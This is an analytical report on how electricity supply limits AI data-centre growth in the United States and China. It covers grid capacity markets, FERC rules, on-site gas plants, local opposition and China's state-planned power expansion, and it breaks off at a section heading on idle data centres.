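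These prices are a small part of a data centre's costs. At $325, a user with a peak demand of 1 GW would pay roughly $110 million a year for capacity, a little over 1% of the $8.5 billion yearly cost of a data centre that size. High capacity prices therefore give developers little reason to wait or build elsewhere. Other customers are affected much more. The monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW factory could rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028, according to an energy company executive quoted by Utility Dive.

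### Texas

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The grid has few links to the rest of the country, so FERC doesn't regulate its wholesale prices. A transmission line inside Texas needs approval from one state commission, and customers across the grid share its cost. Between 2008 and 2014, Texas added about 3,600 miles of lines under this system to carry wind power from the west of the state to its cities.

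Texas has an energy-only market, which pays plants for the electricity they sell and has no auction for future capacity. When supply is short, the wholesale price can rise to $5,000 per megawatt-hour, more than fifty times the usual level. Plants that run only a few days a year have to earn most of their income in those hours. A plant would need about 24 hours a year at that price, before fuel costs, to earn as much as it would from a year of PJM's capacity payments at $325 per megawatt per day.

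Investors in the Texas market bear most of the loss if forecast demand never arrives, but nobody guarantees reserve capacity. In February 2021, a winter storm shut down power plants and gas supplies, and millions of Texans lost power for days while wholesale prices stayed at the limit, then $9,000 per megawatt-hour. The state has since offered low-interest loans for new gas plants, so it no longer relies on market prices alone.

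Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in June 2025, covers new users of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for a study, show that they control the site, provide financial security and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Users that connect after 2025 must let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency before homes lose power. The operator can also tell users with large backup generators to switch to backup power. The law requires state approval for some arrangements in which a data centre takes power directly from an existing plant, because other customers would lose that supply.

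*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) predicts that Texas will absorb new data centres more easily than Virginia. The paper divides projected data-centre demand in 2030 by each region's total generating capacity, which gives a ratio below 0.10 in Texas and between 0.20 and 0.30 in Virginia. This is a useful measure of concentration, but it leaves out imports and whether the lines can carry the power. Virginia can import electricity from the rest of PJM, while the Texas grid has far weaker links to its neighbours.

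### Transformers and other imported equipment

Both regions need the same scarce equipment. PJM reports that gas turbines, and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, now take three to four years to arrive, up from 18 months. A higher capacity price can't make a transformer arrive any sooner, although it may help one developer outbid another for it.

The United States imports about 80% of its large power transformers, mostly from countries such as Mexico and South Korea. Manufacturers often design each one for a particular substation, so a utility can't easily use it elsewhere. Domestic production also depends on a special steel for transformer cores, and only one American company makes that steel. Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia in 2025 but didn't expect to open it until 2028. Until new factories open, American utilities have to compete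 for equipment with buyers in Europe, Asia and the Gulf.

### Does the country have enough energy?

Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres and that the problem is connecting them. Utilities build the grid for the few hours of highest demand, usually on very hot afternoons or cold mornings, so many plants and lines have spare capacity for most of the year. A data centre that could use less power during those hours would need fewer new plants and might not have to wait for every upgrade.

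The best-known estimate comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They compared each hour's demand over several years with the peaks that 22 large American grids already plan for. They found room for 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%.

Reducing a data centre's annual demand by 0.25% is equivalent to shutting it down completely for 22 hours a year. On the Carnegie model's assumptions, a new 1 GW site could earn about $24 billion a year, so this reduction would cost it about $60 million. A one-year delay would cost it about $5.4 billion. Developers have little reason to reduce demand just for cheaper electricity, but a very good reason if it gets them connected a year earlier. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*,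 predicts that flexible users will get power first.

An operator can reduce demand by pausing a training run, moving work to another site, or switching to batteries or generators. Training is easier to pause because the computers regularly save their progress. Inference is harder to move because its demand peaks when people are awake and working (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026, *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*). Sudden changes in demand can disturb the grid, so SPP generally limits large users to changes of 20 MW per minute. At that rate, a 1 GW site would need 50 minutes to shut down. SPP also requires equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect the site remotely.

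Critics doubt that operators will reduce demand as much, or as reliably, as these estimates assume. PJM notes that more than 90% of data-centre demand is continuous and wants better evidence from the industry that AI work is more flexible. The Duke estimate also leaves out limits on individual power lines. A data centre can overload the local substation even when its region has plenty of electricity.

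Cold weather is another difficulty. PJM Interconnection expects winter peaks to grow faster than summer ones, and solar panels produce little power at dawn in January. A four-hour battery wouldn't power a site through a three-day cold spell. After two auctions in which it fell more than 6 GW short, PJM can't claim to have enough capacity at every hour. Gillett's argument is stronger for the country as a whole, and flexible users could probably connect years earlier in many places. Over time the grid would still need more power plants and lines, because each new flexible user takes up some of the spare capacity.

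Some grids already let large users connect before the necessary upgrades are complete, if they accept power interruptions. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a service of this kind for the Southwest Power Pool. Users can stay on it for up to seven years while they arrange a full connection. Other developers build their own power plants to avoid the wait.

### Federal attempts to speed things up

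The quickest federal measure has been to stop old plants from closing. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order a plant to keep running in an emergency. In May 2025 Chris Wright used this authority to keep open the Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two units of the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, days before they were due to close, and he later renewed the orders. Together they can produce about 2.2 GW, but the orders only prevent a loss of supply, and customers pay to keep the old plants running.

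FERC has also approved several shortcuts for new plants. PJM Interconnection moved 41 projects totalling 7.9 GW ahead in its queue, mostly by favouring expansions at existing sites. A new plant can also take over the grid rights of one that is closing (PJM, July 2026). In June 2026 FERC accepted a faster track for up to ten large projects a year (Troutman Energy Report, *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track*, 2026). In SPP, a plant that serves only a nearby large user can use a separate, quicker process. These measures shorten the studies but not the wait for turbines.

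The larger effort began in October 2025, when Wright asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large users. On 18 June 2026, FERC instead ordered the regional operators either to justify their existing rules or to propose new ones. It asked PJM Interconnection for a clear study process, a standard contract to recover the cost of upgrades, services for flexible users, and rules for plants built near large users. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that separate orders are less exposed to lawsuits than a single national rule. One commissioner warned that FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026).

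Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order for PJM didn't settle who pays for network upgrades, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. A repayment contract would protect other customers if a data centre closed early, but it wouldn't by itself change the formula that spreads costs across the region.

PJM also has no settled rule for data centres that are ready before there are enough power plants to serve them. Its independent market monitor proposed making large users wait in a queue until there was enough capacity, according to RTO Insider. FERC rejected the monitor's complaint in spring 2026, finding that the monitor hadn't proved the existing rules unfair, as NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026) reports. PJM preferred to connect these users immediately and, in a shortage, cut their supply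 first unless they had brought new capacity. On 9 October FERC rejected most of that plan too, finding that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026).

Five regional operators filed new proposals on 16 November, as Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM Interconnection now wants to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review. That could match a data centre with a nearby plant and avoid some upgrades, but a year is far longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for studying a large user. Other operators focused on flexible demand, on users that bring their own capacity, and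 on making costs clearer.

Fourteen months after Wright's request, the country still has no national rule for large users. The June orders don't apply to areas without a regional operator, though White & Case notes that FERC kept the original proceeding open so that it could act there later. For now, a developer in Georgia or Arizona depends on the local utility's procedure.

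## What do American developers do when the grid or the neighbours refuse?

Some American developers who can't wait for a grid connection have started building their own power plants, while others build their data centres beside an existing plant or move to a state with a faster process. These choices can save years. But on-site power (generation or storage built beside a data centre to serve it directly) still needs permits and usually a gas pipeline. It also puts a power plant near people who might never have noticed a grid connection.

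The table compares the main options. The costs per kWh and most of the build times come from Newkirk and colleagues. The 18 months for small turbines is the Carnegie estimate. The time for aircraft engines comes from an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, whom Liu (2026) quotes in *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

| Option | Time to power | Cost | Reliability | Main permissions |
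|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas plant | 40 to 42 months | Close to grid prices for the largest plants | High with spare turbines | Air permit, pipeline |
| Small turbines or gas engines | About 18 months | 25 to 30 cents per kWh for a 10 to 20 MW turbine plant | High with spare units | Air permit, pipeline |
| Converted aircraft engines | About 2 years | More fuel per kWh than a large plant | High with spare units | Air permit, pipeline |
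| Fuel cells | Months for the equipment, often longer for the gas | About $3 million per MW to buy | High, because a site has many small units | Air permit, pipeline |
| Solar with batteries | 2 years | 21 cents per kWh in western Colorado, 61 in foggy northern California | Full power in 99% of hours | Land use |
| Existing power plant | Depends on the grid study | Negotiated with the plant's owner | Needs the grid when the plant shuts down | Federal or state approval of the supply |

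### Gas turbines and aircraft engines

The best-known user of on-site gas power is xAI, now part of SpaceX. In 2024 it took 122 days to turn a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into the first Colossus data centre. The grid could supply only about 8 MW at first, so xAI parked trailer-mounted gas turbines outside. By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, had counted 35 turbines from the air, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW.

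None of the turbines had an air permit. The county health department said that portable turbines didn't need one for their first 364 days. In July 2025 it gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 MW.

For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state line from Memphis in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let temporary turbines run for up to a year without a permit. The Memphis buildings could therefore use power produced under Mississippi's rules, although the exhaust drifts over both states. Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, and the civil rights organisation NAACP sued over the turbines that had run without permits.

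xAI has also installed eight generators made from aircraft engines in Mississippi, according to a *New York Times* report that Liu cites. Airlines retire many engines each year, and a workshop can convert one sooner than a manufacturer can deliver a new turbine. One American converter, ProEnergy, gets 48 MW from a type of engine used on the Boeing 747. If xAI's engines are about that size, the eight could produce about 380 MW. The Rystad analyst's advice to developers is to get power quickly and not worry about cost or efficiency.

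Developers use old engines because new turbines are scarce. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years, depending on the model, and the fastest delivery any manufacturer reported was 36 months. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large turbines. They expanded for an American gas boom around 2000 and were left with idle factories when it collapsed, so they have been cautious about expanding this time. GE Vernova planned to increase its output to about 20 GW a year in 2026 and 24 GW in 2028, for customers worldwide.

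That is small compared with forecast demand. Liu reports that Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 70 GW short of power in 2028. The bank expects on-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear projects to close just over half of that gap, leaving a shortfall of 33 GW. The forecast probably overstates the shortfall, because developers won't finish many of the sites they have planned.

Getting an air permit can take almost as long as getting the equipment. Under the Clean Air Act, regulators have up to a year after an application is complete to decide whether to permit a large new source of pollution, and opponents can then appeal. Developers can stay below the emissions threshold for this process by fitting catalysts that remove most of the nitrogen oxides or by using fewer turbines. Starting without a permit, as xAI did, saves time but exposes a developer to lawsuits and fines.

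### Fuel cells, solar panels and existing plants

A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. It emits far less nitrogen oxide than a turbine, but still a lot of carbon dioxide. The main American supplier, Bloom Energy, said in 2025 that it could deliver enough cells for an entire Oracle data centre within 90 days. In January 2026 the utility AEP agreed to pay about $2.65 billion for roughly 900 MW of Bloom's cells for a site in Wyoming, or about $3 million per megawatt. Gas supply problems have delayed the largest project set to use fuel cells, Oracle's in New Mexico.

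Solar panels with batteries need no gas, and they usually need no air permit unless the site has backup generators. In 2025 Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials opened a small data centre in Nevada that runs on solar panels and used electric-car batteries. They built the 12 MW power system in four months, but a site the size of Stargate Abilene would need a hundred such systems.

The cost of a solar site depends mostly on its worst five days of weather, because the batteries have to last through them. Newkirk and colleagues therefore find a large cost difference between two sites in Colorado and northern California that get almost the same sunshine over a year. Their design falls short of full power for about 88 hours a year. Raising availability from 90% to 99% saves computing worth about 20 cents per kWh, but they find no location where going on to 99.9% is worth the cost.

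Building beside an existing power plant avoids the wait for new generation. In 2024 Amazon bought a data centre campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for $650 million. The plant's owner, Talen, wanted to raise the amount it could supply directly from 300 MW to 480 MW, but FERC rejected the change that November. Other utilities had complained that Amazon would rely on the grid without paying its share of the cost. Reactors shut down for refuelling about every two years, so the data centre needs the grid at times. In 2025 Amazon and Talen agreed on a larger supply of 1,920 MW, delivered through the grid. The deal gave Amazon a secure contract but added no power plants to a region already short of them.

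### Moving to another state

Developers can also take a project elsewhere. According to Liu, they are concentrating large new sites in Texas, West Virginia, Ohio, Utah and Pennsylvania, because energy there is plentiful and fairly cheap. A developer that moves has to restart the search for land and the grid study, so moving works best early in a project.

A state's attitude to data centres can also change while one is being built. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, won the Texas governorship in November 2026, which added uncertainty for new projects there, according to DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026). Ohio voters passed local restrictions in the same elections.

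### A refused pipeline in New Mexico

Oracle is the tenant of Project Jupiter, a data centre it is developing with OpenAI near Santa Teresa in southern New Mexico. The site would use 2.45 GW, almost all from its own gas-powered plant. Source New Mexico reports that Doña Ana County backed $165 billion of bonds for the project in 2025. Developers repay bonds of this kind themselves, and their main benefit is a tax exemption.

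The site needs a 17-mile gas pipeline called Green Chile. The company Energy Transfer first expected it to cost $60 million, less than 0.04% of the project's stated value. In early 2026 the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Oracle withdrew its plan for gas turbines that April, according to the trade publication ConstructConnect, and switched to fuel cells, which need the same pipeline.

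The state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the route again in July, citing environmental concerns and the minimal revenue it would bring the state (D'Ammassa, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*, 2026). Energy Transfer then postponed the pipeline's opening from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027 (The Next Web, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, 2026). It also planned to move part of the route onto federal land, where the state commissioner has no authority (Wallstreetcn's *Oracle's "Stargate" Key AI Data Center Natural Gas Pipeline Rejected Twice*, 2026, describes the new route).

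The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a pipeline company with FERC's approval can take even state-owned land, but FERC was still reviewing the Green Chile pipeline in October. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told FERC that its environmental review was inadequate because it left out the data centre's emissions. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* that he compared this to studying a car's fuel line while ignoring its exhaust.

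On 24 September, Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) reported that Oracle had given notice of force majeure to the site's developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl. A force majeure clause excuses a company from an obligation it cannot meet because of events beyond its control. Oracle's share price fell by about 4%.

Oracle can't end the lease, and it said the project was still on schedule. If power arrives too late for the planned opening in 2028, the notice lets Oracle keep paying a lower rent until the site is ready. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project and earns 9% on it during construction and about 11% afterwards, according to a source quoted by Reuters. The difference is about $60 million a year, so the notice would protect Oracle from only a small part of the cost of a delay.

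Oracle has also considered trucking in gas, as it already does at a site near Salt Lake City. Trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). If pipeline gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (BTU) and a fuel cell needs 7 million BTU per megawatt-hour, trucking would add about $740 million a year for each gigawatt. That is roughly 3% of what a new one-gigawatt site could earn on the Carnegie model's assumptions.

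Oracle could afford that, but the deliveries would be hard to organise. A large trailer of compressed gas holds enough to generate about 65 MWh, so each gigawatt would need around 370 trailers a day. Trucks could get the first building or two running, but they are a poor substitute for a pipeline at 2.45 GW.

The air permit was a separate obstacle. The state Supreme Court paused the permit process over the summer and let it resume in September. Heatmap's *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) reports that emails published in October showed independent modelling had found more pollution than the developers predicted. Oracle responded with a new design that would cut permitted emissions by about 35%. In early November the state and the developers asked to postpone the public hearing. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026)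 reports that the buildings already up still had no power.

### Votes and moratoria

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures and Illinois seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Five Ohio towns, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres outright, and another four banned those that use more than 25 MW. That limit would still allow a small data centre for ordinary business use, but it excludes any site that could train a leading AI model.

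The direct effect of these votes is small, because the United States has about 39,000 counties, towns and townships, and some of the Illinois questions were only advisory. Opponents tend to get measures onto the ballot where they are already well organised, so the results don't show how every town would vote. But polls suggest that opposition is widespread. Trapnell cites an October survey in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. A national poll by Heatmap, listed in the newsletter Faster, Please!, found that 75% of Americans opposed data centre development in their area.

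Many local governments have imposed moratoria on data centres without a public vote. A moratorium stops new applications for a fixed period, usually so that officials can write zoning rules for data centres where the existing code has none. Coweta County, Georgia, passed one for 180 days in May 2025, and the city of St. Charles, Missouri, passed one for a year that August. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium on sites above 20 MW in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Some people support moratoria to slow AI itself, but most local campaigns are about the effects on the area.

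Residents who oppose data centres worry about water, noise, higher electricity bills and the loss of land. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises air pollution, which Black environmental groups have campaigned against for years. In Memphis, the turbines stood near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry.

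The severity of these problems depends on the site's design. Evaporative cooling can use millions of litres of water a day at a large site, while a closed loop uses very little but needs more electricity. Backup diesel generators run only during tests and power cuts, so a site with a good grid connection causes little air pollution on most days. On-site turbines run day and night, so a developer that leaves the grid to save time can give its neighbours better reasons to object.

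Some opponents have challenged moratoria in court as unconstitutional (Heatmap, August 2026, listed in Faster, Please!). Landowners who sue usually argue that the government has taken the value of their property without paying for it. That argument is hard to win when the moratorium is temporary. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation.

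State law may help developers more. Pennsylvania's courts require each municipality to allow every lawful use of land somewhere within its borders, so a township can restrict data centres to certain areas but can't easily ban them.

### Do data centres raise household bills?

The sharp rise in PJM's capacity payments is the strongest evidence that data centres raise electricity costs. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the capacity auctions without demand from existing and expected data centres. It attributed to that demand $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total for the three years from mid-2025.

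That is about $7.7 billion a year, in a region of 67 million people. If households pay 40% of it and average 2.5 people, each pays about $115 a year, or just under $10 a month. The estimate includes data centres that developers hadn't yet built.

Bills could rise further as utilities build more lines and plants. Newkirk and colleagues cite a report for Virginia's legislature, which estimated that data centres could add up to $37 a month to a typical household's bill in 2040. It also found that data centres were, at the time, paying the full cost of serving them under the state's existing rates. Newkirk and colleagues also cite a far higher national projection, in which electricity costs rise by as much as 57% in some regions by 2030.

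Between 2019 and 2024, however, electricity prices tended to rise less in American states where demand grew faster, according to researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. In North Dakota, demand grew by more than a third, largely because of data centres and the oil industry, while inflation-adjusted prices fell.

A utility's lines and plants cost much the same however much electricity it sells. If it has spare capacity, a large new customer helps to pay for that equipment, and everyone else can pay less. Once the spare capacity runs out, the utility has to build more, usually at higher prices than it paid decades ago. In a region with a capacity market, the shortage also raises the price paid to all the existing plants. The 2019–2024 comparison mostly covers years when there was enough capacity, and it ends before PJM's higher prices reached customers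 in June 2025. It is therefore weak evidence that data centres will keep bills down in a region that is now short of power.

In *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico*, Pitcock (2026) writes for Oracle that Project Jupiter will not affect residents' electricity bills because it has its own separate, on-site power system. This is nearly true for a single site, which pays for its own plant and doesn't use the local lines. But the site still buys gas that other power plants and homes need. At 7 million BTU per megawatt-hour, Project Jupiter would use about 0.4% of US gas consumption. Dozens of similar sites could raise gas prices, and electricity prices with them.

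### Why developers can't simply pay for consent

In a market-allocated system, a developer can get around a slow grid by paying more for an early turbine, burning expensive fuel or signing a contract with a nuclear plant, and no planner has to agree that its project deserves priority. But it still needs permits, which officials can't sell to the highest bidder. In New Mexico, the county supported the project and federal agencies were willing to hurry, but the land commissioner could still block the route, and the air permit depended on another state agency and the courts.

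Developers could afford to offer far more than they do. By the Carnegie estimate, a year's delay to a site as large as Project Jupiter would cost more than $10 billion, or about $45,000 for each of Doña Ana County's 220,000 residents. The developers promised the county about $360 million over thirty years, or about $55 per resident per year.

A better offer to the county might win over more residents, but it wouldn't have moved the pipeline, because the state's land office owned the land and expected almost no revenue from it. To be sure of opening on time, a developer would have to satisfy every party that can refuse, including some that gain nothing from the project, often without knowing at the start which will object.

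## How does China's planned system supply its data centres?

In China, a handful of state bodies can approve almost everything a large data centre needs, including its land, power plant and transmission line. State companies build plants and lines ahead of demand, so a new data centre usually joins a grid that is already expanding to serve factories and cities. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told China Daily (2026) that Beijing is using cheap power to offset American export controls on advanced chips. The same system has also produced underused data centres and electricity that nobody could use.

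### From five-year plan to power plant

China's legislature adopts a national plan every five years, most recently in March 2026 for the years to 2030. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main planning agency, and the National Energy Administration, which works under it, then write detailed plans for energy. The latest goal is to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity by 2030, two-thirds of it renewable, as Yew and Wen (2026) report in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*.

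Provincial governments turn these goals into projects. Their planning commissions approve most coal, wind and solar plants, while the NDRC approves long power lines between provinces and the cabinet approves nuclear plants. Five generating companies owned by the central government build many of the large plants, and companies owned by provinces build many of the others. State banks lend most of the money. They charge low interest because they expect the state to rescue a borrower in trouble.

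Two state companies own most of the grid. State Grid serves most of the country, and China Southern Power Grid serves five southern provinces. State Grid invested about 650 billion yuan ($97 billion) in 2025, according to China Daily, and more than 2.85 trillion yuan over the five years to 2025. Southern Grid's budget for 2026 is 180 billion yuan.

A project still needs environmental approval and a land permit, but few outsiders can stop it. All land belongs to the state or to village collectives, and residents can't put a data centre to a vote. The city of Zhongwei, in the north-western region of Ningxia, moved farmers off their wolfberry and watermelon fields to make way for a data-centre park, as Groenewegen-Lau describes in *Oceans of data lift all boats*.

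### Why state companies build ahead of demand

China's electricity consumption rose by 5% in 2025, to 10,368 TWh, according to *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026) in 中国信息报, the national statistics bureau's newspaper. The increase of about 490 TWh was slightly more than all the world's data centres used that year.

Growth at this rate makes overbuilding much less risky. If planners build 10% too much, demand catches up in about two years, compared with 19 years in a country where demand grows by 0.5% a year. A Chinese grid company can therefore build a line before a data centre signs a contract, because other customers will probably need the line soon.

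Local officials have their own reasons to build power plants. Construction raises a province's economic output, which helps their careers, and a new plant pays local taxes for decades. In late 2014 the central government let provinces approve coal plants themselves. The provinces approved so many that, from 2016, the central government had to cancel or delay dozens of projects.

Much of the building ahead of demand is in long-distance lines. China's best wind, sun and coal are in the north and west, while most people live near the east coast, often more than 1,000 km away. An ordinary line would waste too much power over that distance. The loss in a line with resistance *R*, carrying power *P* at voltage *V*, is roughly:

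$$P_{\text{loss}} = \left(\frac{P}{V}\right)^2 R$$

Raising the voltage from 500 to 800 kilovolts therefore cuts the loss by about 60% on the same wire. Ultra-high-voltage lines carry direct current at 800 kilovolts or more, or alternating current at 1,000 kilovolts. One 800-kilovolt line can deliver 8 GW, enough for several sites the size of Colossus 2. China opened its first ultra-high-voltage line, 640 km long, in 2009 and had more than 62,000 km of these lines by the end of 2025, according to REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026).

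Some of these lines ran at about half capacity for years. The line from Jiuquan in Gansu to Hunan opened in 2017, but there weren't enough power plants with steady output at the Gansu end to run it at full capacity. State Grid could still recover the line's cost from customers across its network.

### How much capacity China adds

The table uses the National Energy Administration's figures. The 2024 solar figure comes from OPIS's *China's October Solar Installation Slowdown Raises Inventory Pressures*, and the 2025 figures come from PVTIME's *315GW+119GW* and Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. The 2026 figures are the difference between the totals in Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026) and those in 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026).

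| Capacity added (GW) | All types | Solar | Wind | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 430 | 277 | about 79 | about 74 |
| 2025 | 543 | 315 | 119 | 109 |
| January to October 2026 | about 270 | about 130 | about 70 | about 70 |

Published totals for the same year can differ by several gigawatts because some subtract closed plants and others don't. The 2026 figures are less exact because the Administration rounds its totals to the nearest 10 GW.

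The last column matters most for a data centre that runs day and night, because it covers mainly coal, gas, hydropower and nuclear plants, which don't depend on the day's weather. China added 109 GW of this capacity in 2025. That is about two and a half times what all the world's AI chips need, if the 44 GW implied by Epoch AI's data is right. Most of the new capacity will serve other customers or stand in reserve.

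Solar and wind made up 47.3% of China's generating capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22% of that year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Without them, the country had about 2,050 GW, including just over 1,500 GW of thermal plants, mostly coal, as Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) reports. National demand peaked at just over 1,500 GW in July 2025, so capacity without solar and wind exceeded the peak by about a third, before allowing for coal plants under repair or low rivers reducing hydropower. That reserve is comfortable, though far smaller than the total capacity of 3,890 GW suggests.

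Data centres will take only a small part of the new supply. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* forecasts that they will use 289 TWh in 2030, or 2.3% of national demand. Wood Mackenzie's *Powering China's data centres* forecasts 479 TWh, and another Wood Mackenzie estimate is 774 TWh. Even the highest forecast is only about 6% of the national demand that Rystad Energy expects. The rise in data centres' use to 774 TWh would equal about sixteen months of growth in national consumption at the 2025 rate.

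### East Data, West Computing

East Data, West Computing is China's main policy for moving data centres closer to this power. The government outlined it in May 2021 (Pochelyntsev, 2026, *The Race to Power AI*) and launched it in February 2022 with eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres (Hanso, 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*). Some hubs are in the east, around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, and others are in poorer inland regions such as Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou.

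The plan assigns work to data centres by how quickly users need a response. Eastern sites handle payments, games and other services where a short delay matters, while western sites store data and train AI models. Pochelyntsev reports that building and running a data centre in the west costs 50% to 70% as much as in the east.

Planners later gave the policy a second purpose. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) compares the energy plans for 2021–25 and 2026–30. The earlier plan lists data centres as infrastructure to build, while the new one describes computing power as a source of electricity demand that can use surplus wind and solar power. Ma finds that the largest clusters are in the regions that waste the most renewable output. More demand at home would also be welcome because foreign governments are objecting to China's solar panel exports,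 which reached a record 68 GW in March 2026.

The new plan promotes "green direct connection", in which a wind or solar plant supplies a user over a dedicated line. The user can avoid some grid charges and prove where its power came from. It usually also keeps an ordinary grid connection for when there is neither wind nor sun.

### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, is one of the places where the policy has worked best. It is a four-hour drive from Beijing, and data takes less than 5 milliseconds to travel between the two cities. The air is cold enough to cool servers for nearly ten months of the year. Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) reports electricity prices as low as 0.35 yuan (5.2 US cents) per kWh.

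That price is 38% below the 8.34 cents that Epoch AI assumes for an American site. A site paying it would save about $220 million a year per gigawatt of IT power with the same chips, less than 3% of the site's total yearly cost. On average, Chinese industry pays about 30% less for electricity than American industry, according to The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*.

The quick supply of power and land is probably worth more. An executive at the data-centre company VNET told Xinhua that the site of its cluster was desolate when he first visited in 2022. The first phase opened in October 2024. The local development zone now has 22 computing projects under construction and nearly 30,000 building workers. Invezz's *China data center capacity to double by 2030 driven by AI, HPC* (2026) reports that developers including Huawei and ByteDance have secured about 10 GW of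 projects in the Ulanqab cluster.

Most of that capacity doesn't exist yet. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 TWh in 2025, an average of about 0.5 GW, and officials expect it to use 9 TWh in 2026, or about 1 GW. Across Inner Mongolia, computing capacity nearly quadrupled in under two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026 (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). If this figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics on AI computing usually do, it equals about 370,000 H100s, or a quarter of the capacity of one US data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis.

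The city is building a "zero-carbon" industrial park. The government develops the wind and solar plants together and shares their output among the data centres, so companies don't have to negotiate their own supply. Officials expect more than 80% of the park's electricity to come directly from these plants. They have identified room nearby for about 10 GW of wind and solar capacity, which could generate more than 30 TWh a year.

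That would be three times what the city's data centres will use in 2026. But if developers finish all 10 GW of data centres and run them at 60% to 80% of capacity, the centres will need 53 to 70 TWh a year. The local plants could supply only about half of that. The rest would have to come from the wider grid, which still depends heavily on coal.

### Green rules and discounts for Chinese chips

The central government tries to limit how much electricity data centres waste. It measures this by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a site uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The average fell from 1.7 in 2016 to 1.48 in 2023, according to Global Neighbours' *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid*. Industry Asia Pacific's *Rystad Energy forecasts massive growth for China data center capacity* reports that new very large sites must now achieve 1.25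 or less, or 1.2 or less if they are in national hubs. A site whose computing equipment uses 1 GW would draw 1.2 GW in total at the hub limit, compared with 1.48 GW at the 2023 average.

New data centres in the hubs also have to get at least 80% of their electricity from green sources, and some operators in Inner Mongolia already report 85%. Yet about 70% of the electricity that China's data centres use comes from coal, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Pochelyntsev cites. Part of the gap comes from older sites outside the hubs. Operators can also buy certificates for wind and solar power generated elsewhere, perhaps at a different time of day, while their own sites run on coal.

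In November 2025 some local governments began cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese-made chips, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough* in The Strategist. These chips generally use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. A 50% discount would cancel the extra electricity cost of a chip that uses twice as much, but it would not increase the supply of chips.

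### Idle data centres

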